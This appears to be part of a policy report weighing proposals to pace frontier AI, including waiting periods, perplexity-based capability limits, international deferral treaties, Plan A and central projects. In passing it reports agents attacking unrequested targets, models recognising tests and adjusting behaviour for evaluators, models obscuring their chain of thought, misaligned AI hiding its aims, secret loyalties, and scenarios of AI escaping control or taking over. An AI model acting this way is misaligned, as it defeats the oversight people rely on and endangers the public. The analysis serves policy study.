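Two essays that followed in September 2026 treated the condition as already being met. In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), wrote that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer. He wanted companies to continue voluntary slowdowns until they had shared safety standards, and governments to make international coordination a top priority. He thought the strongest argument for training much smarter models quickly was that people would need powerful, aligned AI to protect infrastructure from other AI.

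In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for changing his mind about speed. First, he wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. The evaluation organisation METR later found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help. His second reason was the Hugging Face incident, in which a large group of agents attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack. He worried that a similarly misaligned but more capable group could, within six to twelve months, take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

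The incident is a better argument for developing AI carefully than for developing it slowly. It showed that agents could pursue a goal in ways their developer did not intend, but it gave no evidence of how quickly the next generation would arrive. Kapoor and Narayanan concluded from it that companies should contain their agents better. To use it as an argument for pacing, Amodei also has to claim that capabilities will grow faster than companies can improve their containment, so his argument depends mostly on that claim about speed.

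Amodei also explained why he had not supported a pause in 2023. He thought supporters could not say what researchers would do with the extra time, because the models were too weak to deceive or act independently in any serious way. Studying them to learn about dangerous AI would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thinks current models are so informative that even an extra year or two, if researchers spent it on alignment, could greatly reduce the risk. The safety researchers who told Alexander in 2023 that they already had more than enough to study would probably have said that models became informative enough earlier than Amodei thinks.

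In the September essay, Amodei proposes three steps. First, companies would give outside assessors, called embedded evaluators, continuing, employee-like access to verify whether the companies were keeping their promises. Companies in democratic countries would then coordinate on standards and on limits to unchecked progress, with their governments' help. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they could verify compliance. Amodei committed Anthropic to the first step at once and did not think the steps had to happen strictly in order.

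Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, turned this into an outline for legislation at the end of November. He still opposed stopping or pausing AI, which he considered both infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build it first. The law he wants would rest on five principles. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a hostile article whose author thinks the rules would serve Anthropic, and Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) together describe them as follows:

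1. Developers would assess the risks of a new frontier model before training it or using it internally, as well as before release, and would disclose serious incidents.
2. Government agencies, or organisations that they license, would test models for dangers in areas such as biology, cybersecurity and loss of control. The government could block internal use as well as sale.
3. Embedded evaluators would work inside each company.
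4. A speed limit would make developers wait before using a powerful new model to build its successor.
5. Developers would have to meet safety thresholds before advancing their models further.

Only the speed limit and the safety thresholds in Amodei's programme directly limit the pace of progress. The risk assessments, tests and evaluators would be useful at any speed, and would also give a government the information it needs to judge whether progress has become too fast. Much of the programme would therefore apply even if the step turned out to be slow, which makes it less conditional than OpenAI's 2025 post. Amodei also wants federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed, and to leave companies' existing liability for harm in place.

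Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supports most of this but doubts it would have much effect. He cannot see how to specify a risk report that a determined company could not easily game. He also thinks the companies have given evaluators less than the employee-like access they promised, to protect their intellectual property. This is a serious problem for the whole programme, since Amodei relies on the evaluators to show whether anyone is actually slowing down.

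### How a waiting period would slow the loop

The proposed speed limit is the most concrete part of the programme. A frontier model significantly more capable than its predecessors could not be used to help improve future models' capabilities for the first 60 to 90 days, and a qualified government agency could extend this period considerably. Amodei wants to distinguish ordinary uses of AI in research, such as writing code that filters data, from what he calls full recursive self-improvement, in which models build their successors with no human involvement or understanding.

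Without a wait, a developer can start using a new model to build the next one on the day it is finished. A wait of two or three months would leave the researchers who are improving the next generation with older models, while others study the new model and use it for safety research. According to Freedom Bunker, Amodei compares the wait to a control rod, which keeps a nuclear reaction from running out of control.

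The wait slows development more when the loop is already fast. A 60-day wait makes each cycle about a third longer if a generation takes six months, but three times as long if a generation takes one month. The rule would therefore restrain developers only a little in a slow step and heavily in a fast one, and nobody would have to announce beforehand which was under way. This is probably its best feature, because it will be hard to choose a trigger for anything more drastic.

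The wait would usually delay progress by less than its full length, because older models and human researchers would keep working. A developer could also use the time to gather hardware and ideas, so that the next generation makes a larger jump. Somebody also has to decide what counts as "significantly greater" capability. If the definition is loose, a company might divide one large improvement into several small ones that each fall outside the rule.

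Anthropic has adopted a much shorter wait. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research on making future models more capable, though safety work is exempt. The two waits have very different effects over six generations, even if we generously assume that each delays the next generation by its full length. The last column of the table uses the earlier example, in which society needs nine months for each generation and a new one would otherwise arrive every month.

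| Wait per generation | Time added over six generations | Backlog that remains |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 48 months |
| 14 days | 84 days | About 45 months |
| 60 days | About 12 months | About 36 months |
| 90 days | About 18 months | About 30 months |

The proposed legal wait would provide roughly the extra year or two that Amodei asked for in September. But in a step this fast, a 90-day wait would still leave most of the backlog. The wait would have to last eight months to prevent the backlog entirely, so the agency's power to extend the initial period might matter more than the period itself.

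Häggström did the 84-day calculation for Anthropic's own wait and was scathing about the result. He had earlier compared AI development to driving at 90 kilometres an hour through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, where he thought the only safe course was to stop, and took Amodei to be proposing to slow to about 50. After the November essay, he raised that figure to 85. He thinks it is optimistic to estimate that six generations remain before Anthropic could no longer stop its own AI, and he objects that Amodei will not adopt the longer wait until competitors do the same.

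Amodei describes the 14-day wait as an experiment and "a first small step". The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* reported that Anthropic may lengthen it, and that he thinks even a short delay is enough to keep a new model from starting immediately on the next generation. This is a fair defence of the wait as a trial, because two weeks is long enough to find out whether staff can separate capability research from safety research. Lawmakers would need to know that before writing the rule into law. But the wait barely slows AI development, and Häggström's arithmetic is hard to dispute.

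Outsiders may not be able to learn much from the trial. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that Anthropic itself decides which work counts as safety, and that nobody outside the company saw the original date for the training run it says it postponed. Anthropic had already told investors in October that it was delaying the run by more than a month, and the author believes it did postpone something because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. The Straits Times reported Amodei's claim that the delay helped staff find and fix over 18,000 security issues. If accurate, the claim supports his view that companies can use extra time to improve safety, but only evaluators with real access could confirm the claim.

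### OpenAI's capability limits

On 30 November 2026, the day Amodei's second essay appeared, OpenAI proposed a different way to pace development, which is to limit how smart superintelligence can become relative to people. Its reason is that people might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned system if it were far beyond their understanding. The limits could rise as safety methods improve and people become more capable. OpenAI also wants developers to demonstrate adequate safeguards before they pass each capability threshold.

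A threshold requires a measure, which OpenAI lacked when it suggested a yearly limit in 2023. It now favours perplexity, alongside other evaluations. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. Language models process text in small pieces called tokens, and at each point the model assigns a probability to every token that might come next. Writing *p* for the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, the calculation is:

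log-perplexity = average of −ln *p* over the test text

perplexity = e^(log-perplexity)

A model that always gave the correct token a probability of one half would have a log-perplexity of 0.69 and a perplexity of 2, as if it were always choosing between two equally likely tokens. Lower values mean better predictions. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, which Pachocki wrote, gives approximate values for several of its models on the company's own computer code. The probabilities below are typical values (geometric means) that follow from them if the logarithm is the natural one:

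| Model | Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token | What the model could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% | Converse fluently |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% | Reason productively in steps |
| A recent model | 0.76 | 47% | Produce groundbreaking mathematics |
| Expected next | 0.68–0.70 | About 50% | Unknown |

Pachocki expects further transformative abilities in the 0.68–0.70 range but does not know what they will be. The jump in mathematics felt sudden to him, and he thinks AI could produce a similar burst of discoveries about how to train models as soon as 2027. He therefore wants an industry standard that sets a first limit and defines what developers must achieve before exceeding it.

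OpenAI thinks the first criterion should be monitorability, meaning how well people can tell what a model is doing and why. It has mainly monitored models by reading their chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out before it acts. OpenAI tries not to reward or punish this reasoning during training, so that the model has no direct incentive to hide anything in it. But Pachocki reported in *An Alien Mind* that this method was becoming less reliable. Models now mix their reasoning with messages to people and other AIs, are better at manipulating their own reasoning, and can do more without writing their reasoning down. He gave a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring as an example of an achievement that could allow developers to pass the first limit.

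A waiting period ends on a fixed date, whether or not anybody has learned anything from it, while a capability limit lasts until developers can show that their safeguards work, which might take a week or ten years. If safety research keeps up with capability, the limit doesn't slow development, but if capability advances much faster, the limit could stop progress at the frontier altogether. A capability limit is therefore arguably better than a waiting period for somebody who wants to restrain development only when necessary, provided the measure it relies on is sound.

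Perplexity has serious weaknesses as that measure, and Pachocki lists several of them. Companies test their models on different text, so their figures are not directly comparable. Nobody knows the lowest value a model could reach, and near that floor a tiny improvement may represent a large gain in intelligence. The most awkward problem is that step-by-step reasoning makes models far more capable without lowering their perplexity, so a developer could stay under the limit and still build a much more dangerous system by improving how the model reasons. A METR employee cited in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) doubts that perplexity is exactly the right metric but prefers it to counting compute alone, because much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using compute more efficiently.

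The limits relative to human ability are vaguer still. OpenAI thinks society must decide how far superintelligence should exceed people. Altman called the proposal a high-level idea whose details will matter a lot, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). The proposal doesn't specify who would refuse permission to a company that claimed to have met the standard. OpenAI complains that it makes safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals follow comparable rules, and a shared number would not change that unless somebody outside the companies could check it.

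## The case for government coordination now

Governments can follow the conditional approach only if they notice a fast step while they still have time to respond. Supporters of immediate coordination doubt that governments would notice in time. They think the evidence may become convincing only when the step is nearly over, and that the treaties, inspectors and equipment for a slowdown take years to put in place. They therefore want governments to start limiting AI development before anyone knows how fast the step will be.

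### Why they would not wait for proof

Waiting works only if:

time left once the evidence is convincing > time to agree on limits and build the means of checking them

Setting up verification would probably take several years. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a report from the University of Oxford, concludes that governments could check compliance with AI rules in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. One scheme would require them to build special verification hardware, install it in data centres and set up a facility that both sides trust. Even if this took only two years and everybody recognised an 18-month step in the transition on its first day, the step would be over before the scheme was ready.

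This is a good argument for preparing early, which is what the AI companies' employees asked for in July 2026. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* likewise calls the case for "building the brakes" quite strong, and identifies the hard questions as whether particular limits would be feasible and desirable. To justify using the brakes now, supporters must also claim that limits become harder to enforce the longer governments wait.

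*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) gives several reasons for governments to coordinate now. AI chips are spreading, which makes them harder to track, and states may start building secret facilities once they understand what superintelligence would mean for them. Most importantly, governments can prevent a dangerous AI from existing by preventing its training, which takes thousands of specialised chips. Once somebody has trained it, governments also have to control what people do with it, which requires much more intrusive monitoring. And if the AI can do AI research, it may find methods so efficient that limits on hardware no longer restrain anyone.

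### Christiano's case for slowing down now

Paul Christiano, who proposed the economic test of takeoff speed in 2018, now heads the Alignment Research Center and sits on the board of OpenAI's foundation. Speaking only for himself, he said in November 2026 at the Hinton Lectures, an annual series in Toronto hosted by Geoffrey Hinton, that there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. He meant that AI systems would control what happens on Earth as humans do today, and that anyone trying to stop them would be as powerless as a private citizen trying to stop the American military.

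Paul Christiano thought the chance of an AI takeover would be "something like a coin flip" if developers built AI as quickly and easily as they could. He hopes the real figure is much lower, since developers will probably take some precautions, but he considers the risk exceptionally high even with realistic policies. In an interview (*Paul Christiano*, Patel, 2026), he put the chance of superintelligence within a year at one in three if nobody slows down, and the risk of a takeover in that year at closer to 10% than to 1%.

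These figures are roughly consistent. A one-in-three chance of superintelligence and an even chance of losing control of it give about 17%, which precautions would reduce somewhat. But Christiano says nobody has a model or a comparable past event from which to calculate such numbers, so they are little more than his judgement. He also admits that his most obvious forecasting mistake has been to expect slower progress.

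He would probably slow down now, mainly because he does not think companies and governments are ready to slow down later. If a company builds a very powerful model and delays using it for safety reasons, somebody may steal the model or the methods behind it. The company would then be racing against the thief and could no longer wait. He therefore wants companies to stop improving their algorithms until they can protect their models and research secrets.

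Companies might also fail to notice that something is going wrong. Christiano said that AI systems already recognise some tests and adjust their behaviour to what they think the evaluator wants (Gibbs, 2026, *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*). If an AI tried to escape human control, it could recruit human allies and exploit disagreements between governments, companies and the public. People might not know whether AI had caused an emergency or a government was using AI as an excuse to seize power. A government that waits for an emergency may therefore have to act when its citizens are least likely to believe it.

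The argument from theft seems the strongest of these because it does not depend on what goals AI systems would have. It also supports a limited request, a pause that could end once the companies' security is good enough. However, Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, thinks it is impossible to protect a model from a hostile state if the model runs on commercial servers around the world. If so, companies could hope to secure only the models they keep for internal deployment, and even that would be difficult.

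Christiano's case for urgency also depends on recent trends continuing. In lectures covered by BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026), he argued that AI had produced more mathematical advances in October than the previous decade had, and asked what would happen if AI research sped up in the same way. He conceded that AI research is messier than mathematics and depends more on scarce computing power. METR's finding about Anthropic's faster progress led many people to expect superintelligence sooner. Mowshowitz, in *AI #194*, thinks some of them revised their expectations too far, and advises readers to prepare for drastic change in 2027 but also for a fairly normal 2029.

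### An agreement to defer superintelligence

The most restrictive detailed design is the 2025 proposal by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI. They would halt AI development before anyone builds AGI that can automate AI research, and resume it only when people know how to build superintelligence safely, which they think could take decades. They believe even a 10% chance of human extinction would justify the halt.

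The United States and China would lead the agreement and start as the only members of its executive council, because a small council can change the rules quickly. Every other country would have to join or face pressure to comply. Scher and colleagues estimate that if only the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months, and that if both countries paused, somebody else would catch up in perhaps a couple of years. The two countries would offer other states security guarantees and access to AI infrastructure, and use sanctions where that failed.

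Members would limit training by the total number of arithmetic operations it takes, known as FLOP:

| Operations used to train a model | Rule |
|---|---|
| Fewer than 10^22 | No approval needed |
| 10^22 to 10^24 | Allowed with approval and monitoring |
| More than 10^24 | Prohibited |

People could keep using existing models, but nobody could train new ones on the same scale. The upper threshold would have ruled out even some models that were not the strongest available when the proposal appeared. Training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 operations, and training OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120B took about 5 × 10^24.

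To enforce the thresholds, the members would find the world's existing AI chips, track new ones and send inspectors to the facilities that hold them. Outside those facilities, nobody could keep a cluster more powerful than 16 H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip. Sixteen of them cost about $500,000 in 2025. An H100 can do roughly 10^15 operations a second at the precision commonly used for training, though in practice a developer might get half of that. At that rate, 16 chips would reach the lower threshold in about two weeks and the upper one in about four years.

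Those four years would shrink quickly if research continued. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the operations needed to reach a given level of capability fall by two-thirds every year. After two years of such progress, the same 16 chips could match the result of a four-year run in just over five months. After slightly more than four years, anyone could train a model as capable as today's 10^24-operation models without approval. A single good idea can speed this up further. The transformer, the design behind modern language models, cut the operations needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to almost two years of progress at that rate.

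The members would therefore also have to prohibit research into better general-purpose AI. Scher and colleagues admit that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but see no way to make the agreement last without doing so. They think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for this work, so inspectors could interview researchers and protect whistleblowers. Narrow applications such as self-driving cars would remain legal. If a country broke the rules, the others would begin with diplomacy and sanctions and could go as far as disrupting its projects.

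The proposal leaves open exactly what would end the halt. The conditions might include:

- a field of alignment research with a record of success over many years
- agreement among experts that the methods would work for superintelligence
- strong controls on misuse and on the spread of dangerous models
- a cautious development project that the whole world could monitor

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that under their proposal humanity would forgo useful AI, the United States would give up its lead, inspections might expose secrets, and industry and financial markets would suffer. Governments could also abuse their power to monitor chips and researchers. They argue that the present course is worse in this respect too, because it might leave between one and ten people in control of a superintelligence.

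They thought the agreement would work technically if governments adopted it immediately, but the political will did not exist, and more than a year has passed. AI now does part of the research that produces its successors. By their own reasoning, an agreement that only limits training might no longer be enough, and governments may have to restrict how companies use the models they already have. They suggest adopting the agreement in stages, starting with transparency and confidence-building. This is more realistic politically, but the delay creates the same problem. If the early stages last two years, a training run at the upper threshold will then match what a run nine times as large could do at the start.

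### Plan A, a managed slowdown

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, published a less drastic plan in July 2026. *AI 2040* details a scenario its authors think should happen, called Plan A, in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. One of the authors told Axios (*First look*, 2026) that development should take many years, "maybe a decade or so", when it might otherwise take only one year.

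Kokotajlo explained the plan in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*. The United States and China would sign first, followed by every country that has a major AI programme or controls part of the chip supply chain. Each government would regulate its own companies, without a world regulator, and could check what the others were doing. He thinks this is feasible because about 99% of the relevant computing power is in large data centres that governments could declare to one another. The equipment for checking them would cost less than $10 billion at first.

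The signatories would ban rapid recursive self-improvement but allow steady progress. Developers would also have to publish how they train models and what they do in their research data centres, although customers' conversations would stay private. Kokotajlo expects this openness to improve safety research, expose dangerous practices and let other companies and countries catch up. He sees the last effect as an advantage because he does not want a few chief executives or one president to control the strongest AI.

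Plan A therefore permits AGI, which the deferral agreement would prevent. In the scenario, governments pause development in the mid-2030s, once AI is better, faster and cheaper than top human experts. Developers then use huge numbers of these systems to study alignment. Kokotajlo doubts that human researchers alone could solve alignment in a decade, but he finds it plausible that a billion honest AI researchers, thinking a hundred times as fast as people, could solve it in a few years. If they failed, governments could extend the pause indefinitely.

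Much depends on whether the AIs helping with alignment research are honest. Kokotajlo himself warns that an intelligent, misaligned AI might hide its aims until it no longer has to. Researchers would then be asking untrustworthy systems how to make their successors trustworthy. Scher and colleagues reject a short pause because they think early AGIs may be either too weak to solve alignment or too dangerous to rely on. Plan A's main answer is to give developers more time, so that they could train several AIs independently, have them monitor one another and start again if something looked wrong, all of which is hard to do in three months.

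Even with Plan A's slowdown, world output would roughly double every year, and by 2036–37 only 8% of Americans would have paid jobs. The rest would live well on a dividend paid to every citizen. Governments would have extra years to prevent a loss of control, but courts, schools and legislatures would face more change than they ever have. Plan A would therefore help much more with alignment than with adapting to AI in general.

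The scenario's international deal also has to address compute overhang. *Plan A by AI 2040*, a review of the scenario, describes a cap that lets production of computing hardware and robots quadruple each year, which would increase it a hundredfold in a little over three years. If the deal then collapsed, superintelligence might follow almost at once. The signatories would therefore agree that, in a collapse, any computing power added since the deal would be destroyed. Each side might hold kill switches for the other's new data centres, or build its own in third countries, where the rival could destroy them without killing anyone or starting a world war. Kokotajlo suggests Mongolia for the American data centres and Canada for the Chinese ones.

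Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* questions whether this threat would work. If inspectors took several days to detect a breach, the cheating country might already have built superintelligence. It could also copy its new models and methods elsewhere just before losing its data centres, and begin the next race with a decisive lead. Expert-level AIs could help it find weaknesses in the inspection system. This is a serious objection, because a deal that lets hardware grow and then fails to destroy it could leave the world in more danger than before. A lower cap on hardware would reduce the danger, but would also give up some of the growth that makes Plan A attractive.

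Kokotajlo and his co-authors give something like Plan A a 5–20% chance of happening, and Kokotajlo estimates a 15% chance of total catastrophe even if it does. He still supports it because he thinks a loss of control is more likely than not if the race continues. Scher and colleagues call a 10% chance of extinction unacceptable, so on these figures they would probably accept Plan A only as a step towards something stricter.

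The AI Futures Project favors slowing down before a treaty is in place. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) argues that the United States should pause AI research and development as soon as possible, both to gain time and to show China that it is serious. It should then try very hard to negotiate either Plan A or the deferral agreement. He would have the United States resume development only if China seemed determined to race regardless, and then as slowly as possible without falling behind.

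Lifland also gives a reason to think Amodei's proposals are too weak. His group modelled the 60-to-90-day waiting period and found that it would delay full automation of AI research by about two months, and automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. Lifland calls these results uncertain, but both delays are far shorter than the 12 to 18 months in the earlier example of six generations. His group believes making AI safe will take many years, longer than the American lead over China, so it sees no way to avoid international coordination.

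### A central project

Governments could also take over the most advanced AI work and do it in a single project. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a national version of this. It asked Congress to fund a programme like the Manhattan Project to race to AGI, and to give the executive branch long-term contracting powers and money for leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies.

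The commission wanted to reach AGI before China did, so its programme would coordinate development without slowing it. A national project could slow development only if the government also prevented others from building equally powerful systems and chose to use its lead to work on safety. Even then, rival countries could not easily tell whether the project was being run safely. A country that expected to end up under the winner's power might decide that sabotage was its safest remaining option.

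Supporters of an international project often model it on CERN, the particle-physics laboratory that twelve European states founded in the 1950s to share equipment few of them could have afforded alone. The phrase "CERN for AI" covers two different ideas. One is a public laboratory that works alongside the companies, which might produce good safety research but would not affect their pace. The other is an exclusive project that would bring most of the world's frontier computing power into a few secure facilities and forbid comparable work elsewhere. That would make inspection simpler, because any large unauthorised training cluster would be a violation, whatever its owners said it was for.

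The comparison with CERN is weaker on secrecy. CERN publishes its results, while an exclusive AI project would have to guard its models from thieves and its own members. It would also have to decide who commands the finished system, a question with no equivalent in particle physics.

Researchers at Forethought have considered Intelsat, founded in 1964 to build a worldwide communications satellite network, as a more promising model. Its members voted in proportion to their investment, and the American participant initially held a majority share. The founders began with interim arrangements and negotiated the permanent ones later. An AI project along these lines might appeal to the United States, which could keep much of its control, and to allies who would otherwise get none. It could also start before the members had settled every question.

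But the Soviet Union stayed outside Intelsat for most of the Cold War and set up a rival organisation. That did little harm, because two satellite networks can operate side by side. Two projects racing to superintelligence would be much more dangerous, so an Intelsat for AI that excluded China might end competition among allies without stopping the most important race. Scher and colleagues have a more basic objection to relying on any joint project at this stage: an international body doesn't know how to align superintelligence any better than a company does.

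### Where each design would leave AI

The designs would produce very different worlds even if all of them worked as planned:

| Design | Where development pauses | Who has the strongest AI then | What allows superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deferral agreement | Before AGI that can automate AI research | Anyone with access to existing models | Reliable alignment methods and strong controls, perhaps after decades |
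| Plan A | At AI better than top experts | Several companies in several countries | Solving alignment with AI's help, around 2040 in the scenario |
| National project for AGI | No planned pause | One government and its contractors | No separate condition |
| Exclusive international project | Wherever its members decide | The project | A decision by its members |

Supporters of these designs therefore disagree about more than timing. Anyone who thinks no early AGI will be trustworthy has reason to prefer the deferral agreement, while Plan A makes sense only if people can learn to trust early AGI before building stronger systems. A central project suits people who fear competition between developers more than putting superintelligence in one place. Plan A reflects the opposite priority, since it would put comparable systems in many hands.

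The designs could also follow one another. A monitored global project is among the conditions that might end the deferral agreement, and Lifland would accept either that agreement or Plan A after an American pause. Every design except the national race requires governments to know where large chip clusters are and what their owners use them for. Governments could start collecting that information before choosing an end state, which they would eventually have to do.

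### Whether slowing down now wastes time

Some people who expect a slowdown to become necessary still think it is too early for one. They expect a month of delay to be more useful once researchers have stronger models to study and to use in safety work. They also argue that if public support for a slowdown won't last, governments should wait until a slowdown would help most.

A badly designed early pause could make things worse. *We're not ready*, an older essay, raises the concern that campaigning for a pause would produce only a partial one. Some countries might stop while researchers moved to others, or governments might ban large training runs without restricting algorithms and hardware, which would create a compute overhang.

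Supporters of an early slowdown reply that governments can pause more than once. An early pause would give inspectors practice and set a precedent, and it might also give developers better-aligned AI to use in the next round of research. The strength of this reply depends on how the first pause affects the chance of a second. Suppose a month of delay during the step is worth ten times as much as a month now. A 12-month pause now is then worth 12 units, and the same pause during the step is worth 120. Pausing now gains another 12 units in expectation if it makes the later pause ten percentage points more likely, but its whole benefit disappears if it makes the later pause ten points less likely because voters or companies have lost patience.

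Nobody has good evidence about which of these would happen. But Christiano's argument about theft gives some reason to favour an early pause, because a stolen model could make a later one impossible. The argument is stronger if companies use the early pause to improve security than if they only wait.

Katja Grace, a researcher who studies AI forecasts, thinks people worry far too much about stopping too early. In *Live disagreements with people around me*, Grace (2026) calls the stakes of overregulation "minuscule" next to those of regulating too little. She also doubts that humanity would forget to restart a valuable technology, and compares the worry to refusing to let somebody put out the fire you are burning in because you might never get warm again. She is right that people can usually correct a delay but not extinction. But "minuscule" understates the stakes of a halt that might last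 decades, during which people would die of diseases that better AI could have helped cure.

A short pause would do much less harm. Supporters of a gradual transition cite evidence that organisations adopt AI slowly. That evidence also suggests that most organisations could keep learning from existing models for years, even if frontier models stopped improving.

Geoffrey Irving, a safety researcher who has worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the UK AI Security Institute, wants at least one AI company to pause unilaterally. *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (Irving, 2026) proposes that the company stop training stronger models, move the staff to alignment and products, and resume if its rivals don't follow. The plan limits what the company can lose and gives governments a working example of a pause to build on. In an interview with Tom Reed, Irving estimated that fewer than ten people,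 mostly company heads and national leaders, could slow the race if they agreed to. He thought governments should ideally have acted some time ago, and that the best they can do is act now.

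## The case against government control of the pace

Irving estimates that fewer than ten people could slow the race to superintelligence. If so, those people would also have a great deal of power over everyone else, which opponents of government control consider a danger in itself. They also argue that rules on pace would shield the leading companies from competition and help China catch up. Some think states can restrain one another without an agreement. Few people hold all of these views, since those who fear China may want a stronger government than those who fear tyranny at home.

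### How a single project could make a coup easier

People who seize power illegally have always needed many others to cooperate. Soldiers have to follow orders, officials have to keep working, and technicians have to keep communications running. Any of them may refuse or warn others. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of Forethought argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that advanced AI could remove this protection by doing their work.

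Suppose each of a plotter's helpers has a 5% chance of exposing the plot, independently of the others. The chance that nobody exposes it is about 0.6% (0.95^100) with 100 helpers and 77% with five. Real people influence one another, so these figures are only illustrative, but a plot that needs fewer people is more likely to stay secret.

Davidson and his co-authors worry about AI systems that are openly loyal to the head of an institution, such as military robots built to obey a president. They also worry that an executive or a hacker might insert secret loyalties during training, and that an AI that helps build its successors could pass those loyalties on to them. Even without either kind of loyalty, a small group could have exclusive access to systems far better than anyone else's at planning, hacking and designing weapons.

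A single government-controlled project would create that exclusive access by design, especially if the government forbade comparable work elsewhere. When several companies have similar systems, a plotter in one of them risks the others detecting the plot or helping people resist it. An exclusive project has no rivals, and its secrecy may keep legislators and journalists from learning what its systems can do. If the project answers to a head of government, that person may also command the army.

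A fast step makes this worse because a short lead becomes a large difference in capability. A project with a three-month lead is about 19% more capable than its nearest rival if capability doubles every year, and eight times as capable if it doubles every month. Courts and legislatures would also have less time to notice what was happening.

The proposed safeguards are meant to make a coup require many people's cooperation again. Developers could train models to refuse to help with a coup and have independent auditors check them for secret loyalties. They could also give several institutions access to the strongest systems, so that a legislature or court has capable AI of its own. Governments could buy military AI from several suppliers and ensure that no single person can direct enough of it to take power.

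These measures seem sensible with or without a central project, but they rely partly on the people they are meant to restrain. A president who controls the project may be able to replace its auditors. The measures are therefore most useful if governments adopt them before the systems become powerful, and if progress is fast, they may have little time to do so.

The objection applies much more to a central project than to government coordination in general. A waiting period for every company leaves several companies with strong models, and Plan A deliberately helps others catch up. As Scher and colleagues warn, leaving companies alone could also concentrate power, because the first to automate AI research might pull far ahead of the rest.

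Spreading the technology does not solve the whole problem either. *Mythos and AI enabled coups*, a forum post about the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model, expects comparable abilities to reach competitors and eventually open models. A small group could then disrupt important digital systems with less expertise than before, perhaps when a government was already weak. But exclusive control helps insiders seize power, so the best arrangement is probably somewhere between that and unrestricted release, with strong systems held by several accountable organizations.

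### Whether the rules would protect the leading companies

Companies sometimes welcome regulation because it hurts their rivals more. "Regulatory capture" is an industry gaining control of the officials who are supposed to regulate it. The commentator Erick Erickson made this charge against Amodei's September essay in Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026). He cites as a precedent the Civil Aeronautics Board, a former American regulator that he says approved no new trunk carriers, or major airlines, in 40 years.

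Erickson's main argument is that an audit costs a large company little relative to its size, but a startup may be unable to afford one. A compliance cost of $50 million a year would be 0.1% of revenue for a company that earns $50 billion and half of revenue for one that earns $100 million. Liability for harm depends on what a product does, so a small company with a harmless product would pay little. Erickson complains that Amodei called for audits in his essay and did not mention product liability.

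David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's council of science and technology advisers, told Anthropic and OpenAI to "go ahead" and slow down, since in his view they are the frontier, and to stop asking for permission to form a "cartel". Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (2026) reproduces his post. He argued that the companies already have good commercial reasons to be careful, because a damaging cyberattack would expose them to lawsuits and customers want predictable models.

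Critics also doubt that the evaluators are independent. METR says it takes no money from AI companies, but The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* points out that part of its funding comes from Open Philanthropy, whose co-founder Holden Karnofsky now works at Anthropic and is married to the company's president. Anthropic has also hired the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator, for $1 billion over five years. A firm with a contract that large has a reason to keep its client happy, though none of this proves that anyone would hide a problem. It would be better if a public agency chose the evaluators and paid them from a levy on the companies.

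The usual answer to the argument about costs is to regulate only the largest developers. In the essay, Amodei asked for regulation "that targets all US frontier AI companies", and in 2023 OpenAI's leaders proposed exempting smaller projects. A startup that builds products on another company's model would then pay nothing to comply, and a developer with enough money to train a frontier model could probably afford an audit.

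Erickson thinks a threshold would still favour the incumbents. He argues that if approval depended on model size, Anthropic could get approval but startups could not. A threshold protects small companies while they stay small, but a growing rival would reach it at about the time it started to threaten the leaders. Regulators could reduce this problem by setting clear tests and deadlines, so they could not keep a qualified newcomer waiting for years.

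Erickson considers Meta the most exposed competitor and estimates that its open models are about four months behind the best closed ones. But he also reports that Meta made more than $60 billion in profit last year, so it could easily afford an audit. The more serious problem is that Meta publishes its models' weights, which cannot then be recalled. A rule that lets a government withdraw a dangerous model therefore favours companies that keep their weights private. Such a rule may still be justified for the most dangerous models, but it would give Anthropic and OpenAI a real advantage.

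Sacks's alternative is for the two companies to agree not to build superintelligence, but he also rejects their request for relief from antitrust law, which might forbid such an agreement. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, likewise call the request "a ruse", but they still want properly structured talks on safety. That seems better, since outsiders can limit what competitors discuss without forbidding all discussion.

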